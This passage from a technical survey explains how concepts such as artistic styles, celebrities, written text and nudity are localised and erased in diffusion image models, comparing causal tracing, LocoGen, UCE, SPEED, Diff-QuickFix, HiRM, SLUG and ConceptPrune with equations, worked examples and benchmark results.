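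Causal tracing suggested that cross-attention layers mattered little for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while LocoGen found two cross-attention layers that controlled it. Both findings can be correct. Causal tracing tests whether one layer is enough to bring a concept back. LocoGen tests whether the concept survives when a few layers no longer receive the word for it. Suppose that two layers, A and B, both contribute to a style:

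| How the layers contribute | Restore only A | Replace the prompt only in A |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | The style returns | The style remains |
| The style needs both | The style stays away | The style disappears |

The last column matters most for removing a concept, because if twenty layers can each restore Van Gogh's style, changing one of them is unlikely to remove it.

The two methods also intervene on different things. In the clean run, a self-attention layer's activations already describe a partly finished picture in Van Gogh's style. Copying them into the corrupted run at every step can reproduce that picture there, even if other layers produced the style. An experiment by Basu and colleagues supports this explanation. They added noise to the whole encoded prompt instead of just the artist's name, and restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the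 original image. Since the prompt could no longer supply the content, it must have come from the copied activations.

LocoGen avoids this problem by changing only the text, but it can't find anything outside cross-attention. Its results show which cross-attention layers bring a concept into the image, but not that those layers also store the knowledge of how to draw it. A value matrix could pass on little more than a signal for "Van Gogh", and convolutional layers could turn that signal into brushstrokes.

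### Finding blocks in diffusion transformers

LocoGen's replacement doesn't work directly in models with joint attention, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, because later blocks take in text vectors that earlier blocks have already changed. The solution is to run the replacement prompt through the whole network first, save the text part's output at each block, and insert those outputs into the original run. Like causal tracing, this is a form of activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another.

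Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, used this kind of replacement to check their results, but they chose the blocks with a cheaper measure. An attention layer does its calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads. For each block, the researchers computed how much text token $j$ adds to image position $i$ across all heads $h$:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O \Big\rVert$$

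Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the share of attention that the position gives to the token, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_O$ is the matrix that converts the head's result into the layer's output. Because the formula includes the value vector as well as the attention, a word that receives a lot of attention but has a tiny value vector scores low. The researchers averaged the contribution of words such as "Albert Einstein" over positions, prompts and random seeds to rank the blocks. They then gave the top $K$ blocks, which didn't have to be adjacent, a neutral prompt such as "a person walking in the street".

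The tests covered three models, using 1,108 artists and smaller sets of celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. SANA concentrated most knowledge in a narrow group of blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, replacing the prompt in two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters in the images, but animals depended on many more blocks.

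The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, four of the 28 blocks were enough to suppress the styles of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso's style typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve. Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract, simple styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes largely from giving GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by number of blocks and asking whether the groups matched known features of their styles. For editing, the variation matters more than its explanation, because a fixed set of "style layers" that works for most artists can still fail for Van Gogh, whom many erasure papers use as their example.

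The researchers also compared their ranking with a search through every set of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, which is essentially LocoGen's procedure. Replacing the prompt in the best adjacent set lowered the CLIP score by 0.0232, compared with 0.0194 for the blocks with the highest attention contribution. A measure of style similarity fell by 0.0812 and 0.0700, respectively. The ranked blocks produced about 85% of the full search's effect, and finding them was roughly 28 times faster. The full search had an advantage because it chose its blocks using the same kind of score that measured the result.

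The results of neither approach can be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows in advance which blocks hold a concept. The contribution measure also doesn't determine how many blocks to select, so an editor still has to replace the prompt in more and more blocks until the concept is gone.

### Layers that control written text

The layers that control written words in generated images, such as those on signs and book covers, are easier to find than the layers that control style. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the quoted word, such as "STOP" or "Love" on a sign. They replaced the text input or the text keys and values in one attention layer at a time, and used a character-recognition program to see which word appeared. This is a more direct test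 than a CLIP score because the program can compare the result with the requested word letter by letter.

| Model | Layers that control written text | Attention layers searched | Share of the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 55, 56 and 57 | 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd | 17 | 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 | 24 | 0.23% |

To find out what else these layers control, the researchers gave them a prompt with a different word and scene. The writing in the image moved towards the new word, while the rest of the image still matched the original scene. In Stable Diffusion 3, the match with the old word fell from 0.54 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the match with the new word rose only from 0.23 to 0.30. Replacing the prompt in this layer removed the old word better than it wrote the new one. In DeepFloyd, the match with the new word rose more, from 0.24 to 0.45.

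In DeepFloyd, LocoGen's locations varied from prompt to prompt, but for written text one layer stood out over the whole set of prompts. One possible reason is that copying a quoted word into an image is a single skill that works the same way for any word, while drawing Monet's water and drawing the British monarch may have little in common. If so, "style" and "facts" may be too broad as categories for localisation.

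Röhrich, Hans and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Guidance*, looked for the layers behind written text, human hands and attractive images by skipping layers entirely, leaving only the residual connection around them. With layer $i$ missing, they measured how much the prompt changes the predicted noise:

$$I(c, i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\kappa_t\,\lVert \epsilon_{\setminus i}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\setminus i}(z_t, t, \varnothing)\rVert^2\right]$$

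where $\epsilon_{\setminus i}$ is the prediction without layer $i$ and $\kappa_t$ weights the denoising steps. They calculated this for a prompt with the concept and a prompt without it, and took the difference as the layer's score for the concept. They call this score mutual information and treat high values as a sign that the layer is responsible for the concept.

The formula doesn't obviously support that interpretation, since a high score literally means that the concept still strongly influences the prediction when the layer is skipped. A separate test provides better evidence. The researchers steered generation away from the prediction made with a layer skipped, much as classifier-free guidance steers away from the prediction made without a prompt. This exaggerates what the skipped layer contributes. Exaggerating layers with higher scores tended to improve spelling, hands or aesthetics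 more, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

For written text in Stable Diffusion 3, this second test ranked layer 7 first, followed by layers 11 and 4, whereas Staniszewski and colleagues had singled out layer 10. The papers may number the layers differently, so 10 and 11 could be the same layer, but that wouldn't explain why layer 7 ranked first. The two tests also measure different abilities. Replacing keys and values shows where the model takes in the word it has to write, while skipping a whole layer also affects how well it draws the letters. Röhrich and colleagues advise repeating the ranking for every new model. In their results, the top layer for text was 7 in Stable Diffusion 3, 15 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 11 in FLUX.

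### Choices that the prompt leaves open

All these experiments concern things that the prompt names or that the researchers chose to improve. But a prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender or age, so the model has to fill in both. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers where this happens. They generated many images from such open prompts and labeled each one with a classifier, for example as a man or a woman. Then, for each layer and denoising step, they trained a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, to predict the label from the layer's activations.

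In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and worked best around the middle of the network. This makes sense, because a prompt that doesn't mention gender has no gender information for cross-attention to pass on. The researchers suggest that the choice of gender begins in the random starting noise, and that self-attention then makes separate hints, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, consistent.

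A probe can show that information is present in a layer, but not that the layer put it there or that later layers use it. The researchers therefore also changed the activations. They added a vector that pointed from one label towards the other and measured how far the resulting images were from an even balance, with zero as the ideal:

| Where they added the vector | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
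| Nowhere | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| After cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| After self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

They also compared the selected layers with random ones, a control that the human study of LocoGen lacked. In SDXL, they tried to turn "a photo of the USA president" into Barack Obama by steering 20 of the 70 self-attention layers. The 20 layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more. The selection clearly helped, but the 51% success rate with random layers suggests that many layers have some influence on which president appears.

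Zaleska and colleagues argue that the model uses one mechanism to follow explicit instructions and a different one to settle choices the prompt leaves open. In their experiments, probes could often distinguish the activations for "a photo of a person" from those for "a photo of a man", even when both images showed a man. But the two prompts give the network different text, so we should expect some difference in the activations. They also found that vectors learned from explicit prompts balanced gender just as well as vectors learned from open ones (0.087 and 0.089), which is evidence against separate mechanisms.

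The advantage of self-attention also depended on the type of intervention. Fine-tuning the layers, instead of adding a vector, gave the better balance in self-attention for gender, but in cross-attention for age and race.

Details that a prompt leaves open matter for erasure because a model can produce unwanted content that nobody asked for. Many of the I2P prompts used to test nudity edits don't mention nudity. If self-attention layers help determine whether a figure wears clothes, an edit to the cross-attention key and value matrices could remove the response to the word "nude", yet the model could still produce nudity for some of these prompts. Zaleska and colleagues tested gender, age, race and presidents but not nudity, so this remains a plausible extension of their findings.

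## How is a whole layer edited?

After choosing which layers to change, an editor needs new weights for them, either from retraining or from a closed-form edit.

### Fine-tuning layers with ESD

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) dates from 2023, and later papers often use it for comparison. It trains a copy of the model on the original model's own predictions, so it needs no collection of images. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* describes this training as negative guidance. ESD teaches the network to make the opposite of the change that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. The training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

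$$\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \big[\epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_0(z_t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing)\big)\big] \Big\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the original network, $c$ is a prompt naming the target, and $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the strength. After training, the words "Van Gogh" push the image away from his style, and guidance amplifies that push.

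ESD has two versions, ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains the rest of the U-Net. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, tested both on nudity. ESD-u reduced the number of images that NudeNet flagged by 64%. Their own edit to the cross-attention layers reduced it by 49%, and ESD-x did about as well. This fits the idea that layers outside cross-attention help determine whether a figure wears clothes, but ESD-u also changes far more weights, which could explain the larger reduction. ESD-u also altered ordinary COCO images more than ESD-x did, with an LPIPS of 0.23 compared with 0.18.

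ESD-u was less precise with objects. Across the ten ImageNette classes, it lowered average classification accuracy on the target class from 78% to 13%, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78% to 63%. Churches were the hardest to remove, and the classifier still recognised one in 54% of the images. The edited model left out crosses and tinted windows but still drew the building. Gandikota was also the lead developer of ESD, so these weak results are unlikely to be due to a competing researcher choosing poor settings.

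### The equation behind UCE

UCE (Unified Concept Editing), the method that Gandikota and colleagues compared with ESD, needs no training. It recalculates every key and value matrix in the cross-attention layers, one at a time. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix and $W$ the new one. The editor supplies text vectors for three groups of concepts: targets $c_i$, an anchor $a_i$ for each target, and concepts to protect, $p_j$. The new matrix should minimise

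$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - W_0 a_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \mu\sum_j \lVert W p_j - W_0 p_j\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert W - W_0\rVert^2$$

The first term removes the concept by pushing the new matrix to return for "Van Gogh" what the old one returned for "painting". The second term preserves protected concepts by penalising any change in their outputs. The third keeps the whole matrix close to the original. $\mu$ weights the second term and $\lambda$ weights the third.

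The whole expression is a sum of squares, so its minimum lies where the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (W c_i - W_0 a_i)\,c_i^{T} + \mu\sum_j (W - W_0)\,p_j p_j^{T} + \lambda\,(W - W_0) = 0$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to the left gives $WM$, where

$$M = \sum_i c_i c_i^{T} + \mu\sum_j p_j p_j^{T} + \lambda I$$

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of $M$ gives the solution:

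$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_i a_i c_i^{T} + \mu\sum_j p_j p_j^{T} + \lambda I\Big)M^{-1}$$

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, $M$ is a 768 × 768 matrix regardless of how many concepts the editor lists. It doesn't depend on $W_0$, so its inverse can be computed once and used for all 32 matrices. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

Gandikota and colleagues write the main formula without the third term and with $\mu = 1$. Without that term, $M$ has no inverse if the listed vectors don't span all 768 dimensions, so they add the 768 coordinate directions as extra vectors to protect, which has the same effect as the third term. An earlier method, TIME, had the removal and stay-close terms but no list of protected concepts.

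For a single target $c$ with anchor $a$, subtracting $W_0$ shows what the edit does to any other text vector $x$:

$$(W - W_0)\,x = W_0(a - c)\cdot\big(c^{T} M^{-1} x\big)$$

The last factor is a single number, so the edit moves every concept's output in the same direction, from the target's old output towards the anchor's. Only the distance varies between concepts, and without a protected list it depends on how much $x$ overlaps with the target.

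### A worked example

Real text vectors have 768 numbers, but two are enough to follow the calculation. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The target is $(1, 0)$, the anchor is $(0, 1)$, a neighbouring concept is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. With nothing protected,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}0.09 & 0\\ 0.91 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

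The target now maps to $(0.09, 0.91)$, which is almost the anchor. The neighbour maps to $(0.05, 1.35)$, a distance of 0.77 from where it started. Protecting the neighbour with $\mu = 1$ gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1.46 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.74\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}0.13 & 0.56\\ 0.87 & 0.44\end{pmatrix}$$

The target maps to $(0.13, 0.87)$, so the removal is only slightly weaker, while the neighbour moves by just 0.10. This looks like an excellent bargain until we check the anchor, which the first edit left alone and the second moves by 0.80. If the anchor were "painting", the edited model might no longer draw ordinary paintings properly. Protecting the anchor as well spreads the damage:

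| Protected concepts | Target maps to | Neighbour moves by | Anchor moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.77 | 0 |
| Neighbour | (0.13, 0.87) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Neighbour and anchor | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.40 | 0.29 |

In two dimensions, the equation can satisfy only two independent constraints, and by the last row there are three. Real text vectors have many more dimensions, so the equation can satisfy many more constraints, but an editor trying to protect a thousand concepts will run into the same problem.

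### How well UCE works

In the ImageNette test, UCE lowered average accuracy on the target to 2.6%, and accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. Gandikota and colleagues got this result without protecting any concepts. However, the SEE benchmark showed that UCE does considerably more damage when the test includes close relatives of the target.

They also erased artists in bulk, choosing some of 1,000 artists to erase and protecting the rest:

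| Artists erased | CLIP score on COCO | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that UCE can erase up to 100 artists before it harms the model, although the CLIP score has already dropped by more than a point by then. The model collapses between 100 and 500 artists, and they suggest this is because a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The collapse could also occur because each additional artist to erase is one fewer to protect, and because 1,000 artists can't all have linearly independent vectors in 768 dimensions.

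Preserving artists whom the editor didn't list requires protecting many others. When the researchers erased only ten artists, they had to protect at least 500 others to keep a third group, neither erased nor protected, nearly unchanged.

### Forbidding changes to protected concepts

UCE balances preservation against removal, so protected concepts still change a little, and these small errors add up as the number of targets grows. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead requires that the edit not change the output for a protected concept at all.

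The rule uses the null space of the protected concepts, which consists of every direction at right angles to all their vectors. Li and colleagues stack the protected vectors into a matrix $C_0$ and apply singular value decomposition to $C_0C_0^{T}$. This procedure splits the 768-dimensional space into perpendicular directions and gives each a number, its singular value, for how strongly the protected concepts use it. The directions with a value of zero form the null space. From these the method builds a projection matrix $P$, which removes everything else from a vector, so that $Pp_j = 0$ for every protected concept. The editor then looks for an update $\Delta$ that minimises

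$$\sum_i \lVert (W_0 + \Delta P)\,c_i - W_0 a_i\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

For any $\Delta$, $(W_0 + \Delta P)p_j = W_0 p_j$. In the two-dimensional example, with the neighbour protected this way and a weight of 0.1 on the last term, the target maps to $(0.14, 0.86)$ and the neighbour doesn't move, but the anchor moves by 0.92. If the editor protects the anchor too, no unprotected directions remain and the edit can't change anything.

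The same shortage arises in real models. The number of free directions is 768 minus the number of independent directions among the protected concepts, so a long and varied list leaves no null space. The usual remedy is to treat small singular values as zero, but then the edit changes protected concepts again. Li and colleagues found that images of protected concepts got worse as the list grew.

SPEED therefore refines the list of concepts to protect. It first calculates an update with no protection, measures how far that update would move each concept on the list, and keeps only those that would move more than average. It then adds copies of these concepts, shifted slightly in the directions to which the matrix responds least, so that the protection also covers similar meanings. Finally, it keeps the matrix's output unchanged for vectors that matter in every prompt, such as the one for the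 start-of-text token.

This filter can drop a concept that needs protection. In the worked example, the anchor doesn't move at all without protection, so the filter would drop it from the list, and the protected edit would then move it by 0.92. The same can happen with longer vectors whenever a protected concept overlaps with both the target and a concept that the filter dropped.

Another way to save room is to protect only the strongest directions that the listed concepts share, such as the 200 with the largest singular values. A listed concept can then change, but by at most the size of the update multiplied by the 201st singular value, so the editor can choose how many directions to protect based on the worst case.

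SPEED can erase 100 concepts in five seconds. In a test reported in *Localized Concept Erasure*, it erased 50 celebrities. A classifier then recognised the erased celebrities in 3.5% of the images, and the celebrities meant to be kept in 88.5%. The remaining losses are consistent with the mathematics, because exact protection applies to a text vector and CLIP gives the same name a different vector when other words come before it. For example, protecting "Tom Hanks" doesn't fully protect "a photo of Tom Hanks in the rain".

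### Letting language models write the edit

Once the equation is settled, an editor still has to decide which prompts to use, what to protect, and how to divide the change among the 32 key and value matrices. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (Gao, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether language models make these decisions better than a fixed recipe. The edits changed concepts rather than erasing them. For example, one made Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a green cat whenever a prompt mentioned a cat.

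For each of 24 edits, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that proposed up to eight ways of changing the matrices. A search procedure then combined up to four of them, using a CLIP-based score to decide how much of each to apply. The main control was a hand-written extension of TIME that used the same search procedure and the same prompts to protect. A vision-language model judged an image a success only if it contained the subject and matched the requested description.

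The researchers' preregistered main comparison used programs that Opus had revised based on the results of its first attempts. These programs did no better than the control. On the original prompts, their success rate was 0.3 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 6.2 points lower to 5.9 higher. On variations of those prompts, it was 6.0 points lower.

Astra's first attempts did better, succeeding in 37.7% of images on prompts with new scenes, compared with 27.7% for the hand-written control. The unedited model reached only 40.4% even when the prompt asked for the change directly, so there was little room for a higher score. But this comparison was exploratory, one of 288 that the researchers examined, and the result is not statistically significant under the strictest correction for that many comparisons.

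Astra then rewrote its programs after seeing scores and sample images, which cancelled the gain. The CLIP measure rose by 6.2 points, but the success rate fell by 9.7. In one example, the image still counted as a success under CLIP although the cat had disappeared. This is an example of circular evaluation within an editing method. The feedback favored images that resembled the words "green cat", and a green scene without a cat resembles them fairly well.

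All 24 of Astra's first programs blocked changes along protected directions, much as SPEED does, and none of Opus's did. This null-space constraint may plausibly explain Astra's success, but Astra's programs also had many more example prompts than the control, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The experiment provides clearer evidence about UCE's preservation term. Adding the protected prompts to UCE raised accuracy on closely related subjects, which should have stayed the same, from 73.0% to 86.8%. Success on the original prompts fell only from 40.6% to 39.6%. As in the worked example, protecting neighbours reduced removal very little, though UCE's success rate was already well below TIME's 71.2%.

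### Changing a few cross-attention layers

LocoEdit, by Basu and colleagues, applies a similar equation to far fewer matrices because it edits only the cross-attention layers that LocoGen selects. It has a removal term and a stay-close term with $\lambda = 0.01$, but no list of protected concepts. It uses many pairs of prompts, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting", rather than a single pair of vectors, and takes the vector of the subject's last token from each prompt.

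Editing a style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way means recalculating two of the 16 layers. Both are in the wide middle part of the U-Net, so although they are only an eighth of the layers, they hold about 3.9 million weights, a fifth of all the weights in the key and value matrices.

By CLIP score, LocoEdit removed styles about as well as ESD and objects slightly less well. Basu and colleagues explain that it changes the distinctive features of a character such as Snoopy instead of replacing the whole figure, which they consider enough for a trademark. The edits affected style less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL than in version 1.5. On 320 ordinary prompts, the CLIP score fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit and to 29.40 after an object edit. These prompts placed common objects in four settings, so the scores are weak evidence of how the edits affect other artists or other cartoon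 dogs.

LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, where the edited model produced images that made no sense. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 text encoder. In CLIP, a token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the vector for "Gogh" sums up the whole name. In T5, information flows in both directions, so the tokens around "Gogh" also carry the style. Redirecting only "Gogh" leaves the style in the other tokens, but redirecting all of them could destroy much of the prompt.

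That explains why the style might survive, but not why the images stopped making sense. Perhaps the two-way flow makes the vectors in a prompt more alike, so an unprotected edit aimed at one also moves the rest. Either way, the problem affects any closed-form method that redirects only the last token, including UCE.

### Changing the text encoder

An editor can also leave the denoising network alone and change the text vectors before they reach it. Diff-QuickFix does this with one matrix, in the encoder's first self-attention layer, where Basu and colleagues had found the only causal state. The matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, is the last one in the layer and has about 590,000 weights. Diff-QuickFix recalculates it with a removal term and a stay-close term:

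$$\sum_i \lVert W_{\text{out}}\, k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W_{\text{out}} - W'_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$$

Here $W'_{\text{out}}$ is the original matrix, $k_i$ is its input vector from the target's last token, and $v_i$ is the original output for the anchor. The edit takes less than a second, which Basu and colleagues report is about 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning. It removed styles and objects about as well as ESD by CLIP score, and could remove ten at once.

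Nudity was harder to remove without affecting other images. When *Localized Concept Erasure* retested Diff-QuickFix, the share of images from I2P prompts that contained nudity fell from 17.8% to 2.0%, but the CLIP score on COCO also fell, from 31.5 to 28.9. The researchers argue that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it depends on combinations of features, such as posture and exposed skin. The first layer holds only some of these features, and many other concepts share them.

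Their own method, HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection), therefore separates the place where the weights change from the place where it measures success. It trains only the first block of the text encoder, about seven million weights, but the training objective looks at the output of the last block:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t^{(L)} - s\,r_t\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector for token $t$, $r_t$ is the vector it should move towards, $s$ sets the length, and $T$ is the number of tokens. One version uses random vectors for $r_t$, and another uses the vectors of a broader concept, such as "painting". Nudity has no obvious broader concept. For this, HiRM takes the difference between the vectors of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtracts it from the vectors of the prompt it wants to redirect.

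With this second version, nudity fell to 0.7% and the CLIP score only to 30.6. This result seems to depend on choosing the last block. When the researchers pushed the first block's output towards random vectors instead, nudity almost disappeared, but the CLIP score on a smaller set of COCO prompts fell from 31.0 to 18.7.

The edited encoder also works in other models that use CLIP. In FLUX, where much of the prompt arrives through T5, it reduced nudity on I2P prompts only from 4.5% to 3.2%, but it left the CLIP score at 30.8. Combining it with edits to the denoising network can bring new side effects. When an encoder edited to remove nudity was added to the model from which SPEED had removed the 50 celebrities, accuracy on the celebrities it should have kept fell from 88.5% to 79.3%. Anyone who downloads the model can also undo the edit by putting the original CLIP encoder back, because the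 encoder is a separate part.

SLUG (Single Layer Unlearning Gradient) doesn't assume that the first layer is always the right one. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, choose a layer for each concept with two measures. They start from images of the target with matching captions and a second set of images to preserve. For each set they calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights most increases the training loss. For layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$,

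$$\text{importance}(l) = \frac{\lVert g_l^{\text{forget}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}, \qquad \text{alignment}(l) = \cos\!\big(g_l^{\text{forget}},\, g_l^{\text{retain}}\big)$$

High importance means a relatively small change to the layer affects the target strongly. Low alignment means the change has little effect on everything else. SLUG keeps the layers for which no other layer is better on both measures, and picks one of these. It then moves that layer's weights in a straight line, in the direction that makes the target's images and captions less similar, and tries ten step sizes to find the best one. For Stable Diffusion, it edits a layer of the text encoder. In one example, prompts for Elon Musk produced electronic circuits after the edit, while Mark Zuckerberg remained recognisable.

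The methods for which scores are available on *UnlearnCanvas* compare as follows. The figures are percentages, and higher is better in every column:

| Method | Part changed | Styles removed | Other styles kept | Objects removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net layers, by training | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| UCE | All key and value matrices | 98.4 | 60.2 | 94.3 | 39.4 |
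| Diff-QuickFix | One matrix in the text encoder | 96.4 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| SLUG | One layer of the text encoder | 86.3 | 84.6 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| HiRM, broader concept | First block of the text encoder | 96.2 | 92.7 | 96.2 | 97.8 |

Diff-QuickFix and HiRM remove nearly as much as UCE and keep far more. HiRM's advantage over the simpler Diff-QuickFix is small for objects and absent for styles, so the main reason to choose HiRM is its results on nudity. The table doesn't show that the text encoder is a better place to edit in general, because the methods also differ in their anchors, their strength and how they find new weights. UCE's 39.4% is also hard to reconcile with its excellent ImageNette results. UCE may need different settings on the benchmark's fine-tuned model.

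SLUG is weaker at removal than any other method in the table. Its main advantage is speed, at 39 seconds per edit compared with 434 for UCE and 6,163 for ESD. Cai and colleagues still rank it first overall, using an average of accuracy, image quality, running time and memory. They express each gap as a fraction of the best score, so taking ten times as long as SLUG counts against a method far more than failing to remove a quarter of its targets. That ranking is useful to a company that has to process thousands of removal requests, but not to an artist who wants one style removed.

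## How are single neurons and weights found and switched off?

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, normally to make the network smaller. Removing a concept this way requires choosing which weights to switch off, but not calculating new ones. The choice is hard because the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million weights, far too many to test one at a time.

### ConceptPrune: weights that respond to the concept

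Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), in *ConceptPrune*, searched the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers has two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. The first matrix expands the vector $z$ at each image position into a longer vector of hidden activations $h$, and the second compresses that into the layer's output:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad \text{output} = W_2 h$$

ConceptPrune zeroes entries of $W_2$. The paper calls these entries "skilled neurons", but each one is a single weight.

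To find them, the researchers write pairs of prompts with and without the target, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", for 20 everyday things. They run both prompts from the same starting noise and record the hidden activations. At each denoising step, every weight then gets two scores, one for each set of prompts:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert h_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert h_j\rVert_2$ measures how strongly hidden activation $j$ responds across all the prompts and image positions. The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores, whereas ConceptPrune deletes some of those with the highest.

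A weight counts as skilled if its score with the target is among the top $k$% in its row of the matrix and is also higher than its score without the target. The following invented row has four weights, with $k$ set to 50%:

| Weight | Activation with / without target | Score with / without target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 / 3 | 3.0 / 1.5 | Zeroed |
| −0.9 | 2 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 2.25 | Kept: not in the top half |
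| 0.2 | 10 / 4 | 2.0 / 0.8 | Kept: not in the top half |
| 0.8 | 3 / 3.5 | 2.4 / 2.8 | Kept: higher without the target |

The third activation responds most to the target, but its weight is too small to be removed. The size of a weight is the same in both scores and cancels out when we compare them, so the comparison depends only on the hidden activation. All weights attached to that activation therefore pass or fail together. The comparison also requires no minimum difference, so an activation that is 1% stronger with the target passes, as does one that is three times stronger.

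### Which steps and which layers

The scores change from step to step, but the edit has to be permanent. Chavhan and colleagues therefore combine the selections from the first few of the 50 denoising steps into one list, and use the pruned matrices throughout generation. They tried $k$ from 0.5% to 5%. For artistic styles and ImageNette objects they chose 2% and the first 10 steps, and for nudity 1% and the first 9. Using fewer steps missed some weights, while using more than 10 visibly damaged the images.

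It's unclear how the selections from different steps combine. The formula in the paper takes their union, so a weight that qualifies at a single step goes on the list. Nguyen and colleagues, who reran the method, describe an extra threshold that keeps only weights that qualify repeatedly. A union of ten selections of 2% could cover 20% of a matrix, but Chavhan and colleagues report final lists of 1% to 3%. Either the same weights qualify at almost every step, or the threshold removes most of the others.

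Chavhan and colleagues put the total at about 0.12% of the model's weights. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts 0.99 million weights, or 0.09%. Both figures seem to describe the same edit, to 2% of the second feed-forward matrices, with 0.12% being its share of the U-Net and 0.09% its share of the whole model.

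The researchers chose these matrices after trying the same procedure on other parts of the model. Pruning the second feed-forward matrices reduced the number of images with nudity by 94%, compared with 68% for the first feed-forward matrices, 46% for the cross-attention value matrices and 9% for the text encoder. Pruning the cross-attention keys distorted objects and textures. The researchers used the same share of weights, 2%, in each case, but the matrices differ greatly in size, so the edits deleted different numbers of weights.

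They also ran a reverse test, zeroing high-scoring weights whose scores were higher without the target. In their sample images, the object disappeared and Van Gogh's style remained. This is good evidence that the comparison separates style from object, although they report no measurements.

The method can also change something the prompt doesn't mention. In an earlier version of the paper, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) compared prompts about men with prompts about women, zeroed the weights tied to one gender, and then prompted the model for people in 35 professions. The gender changed in 87% of cases on average. This required a much larger edit, with $k$ at 5% and the first 20 steps, and it sometimes removed the person.

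On ImageNette objects, Chavhan and colleagues report 1.7% accuracy on the erased class and 85.9% on the other nine. The second figure is suspiciously high, since the unedited model reached only about 78% in the tests of UCE and CAD. Deleting weights is unlikely to make the other objects easier to recognise, so the groups probably generated or scored their images differently. Nguyen and colleagues reran the method with a guessed threshold and got 13% and 66%.

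### Requiring a persistent response

Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, made the selection stricter so that they could remove several concepts at once. Their score multiplies Wanda's by a measure of whether the input $x_j$ actually moves together with the output $y_i$:

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert x_j\rVert_2\cdot|\cos(x_j, y_i)|$$

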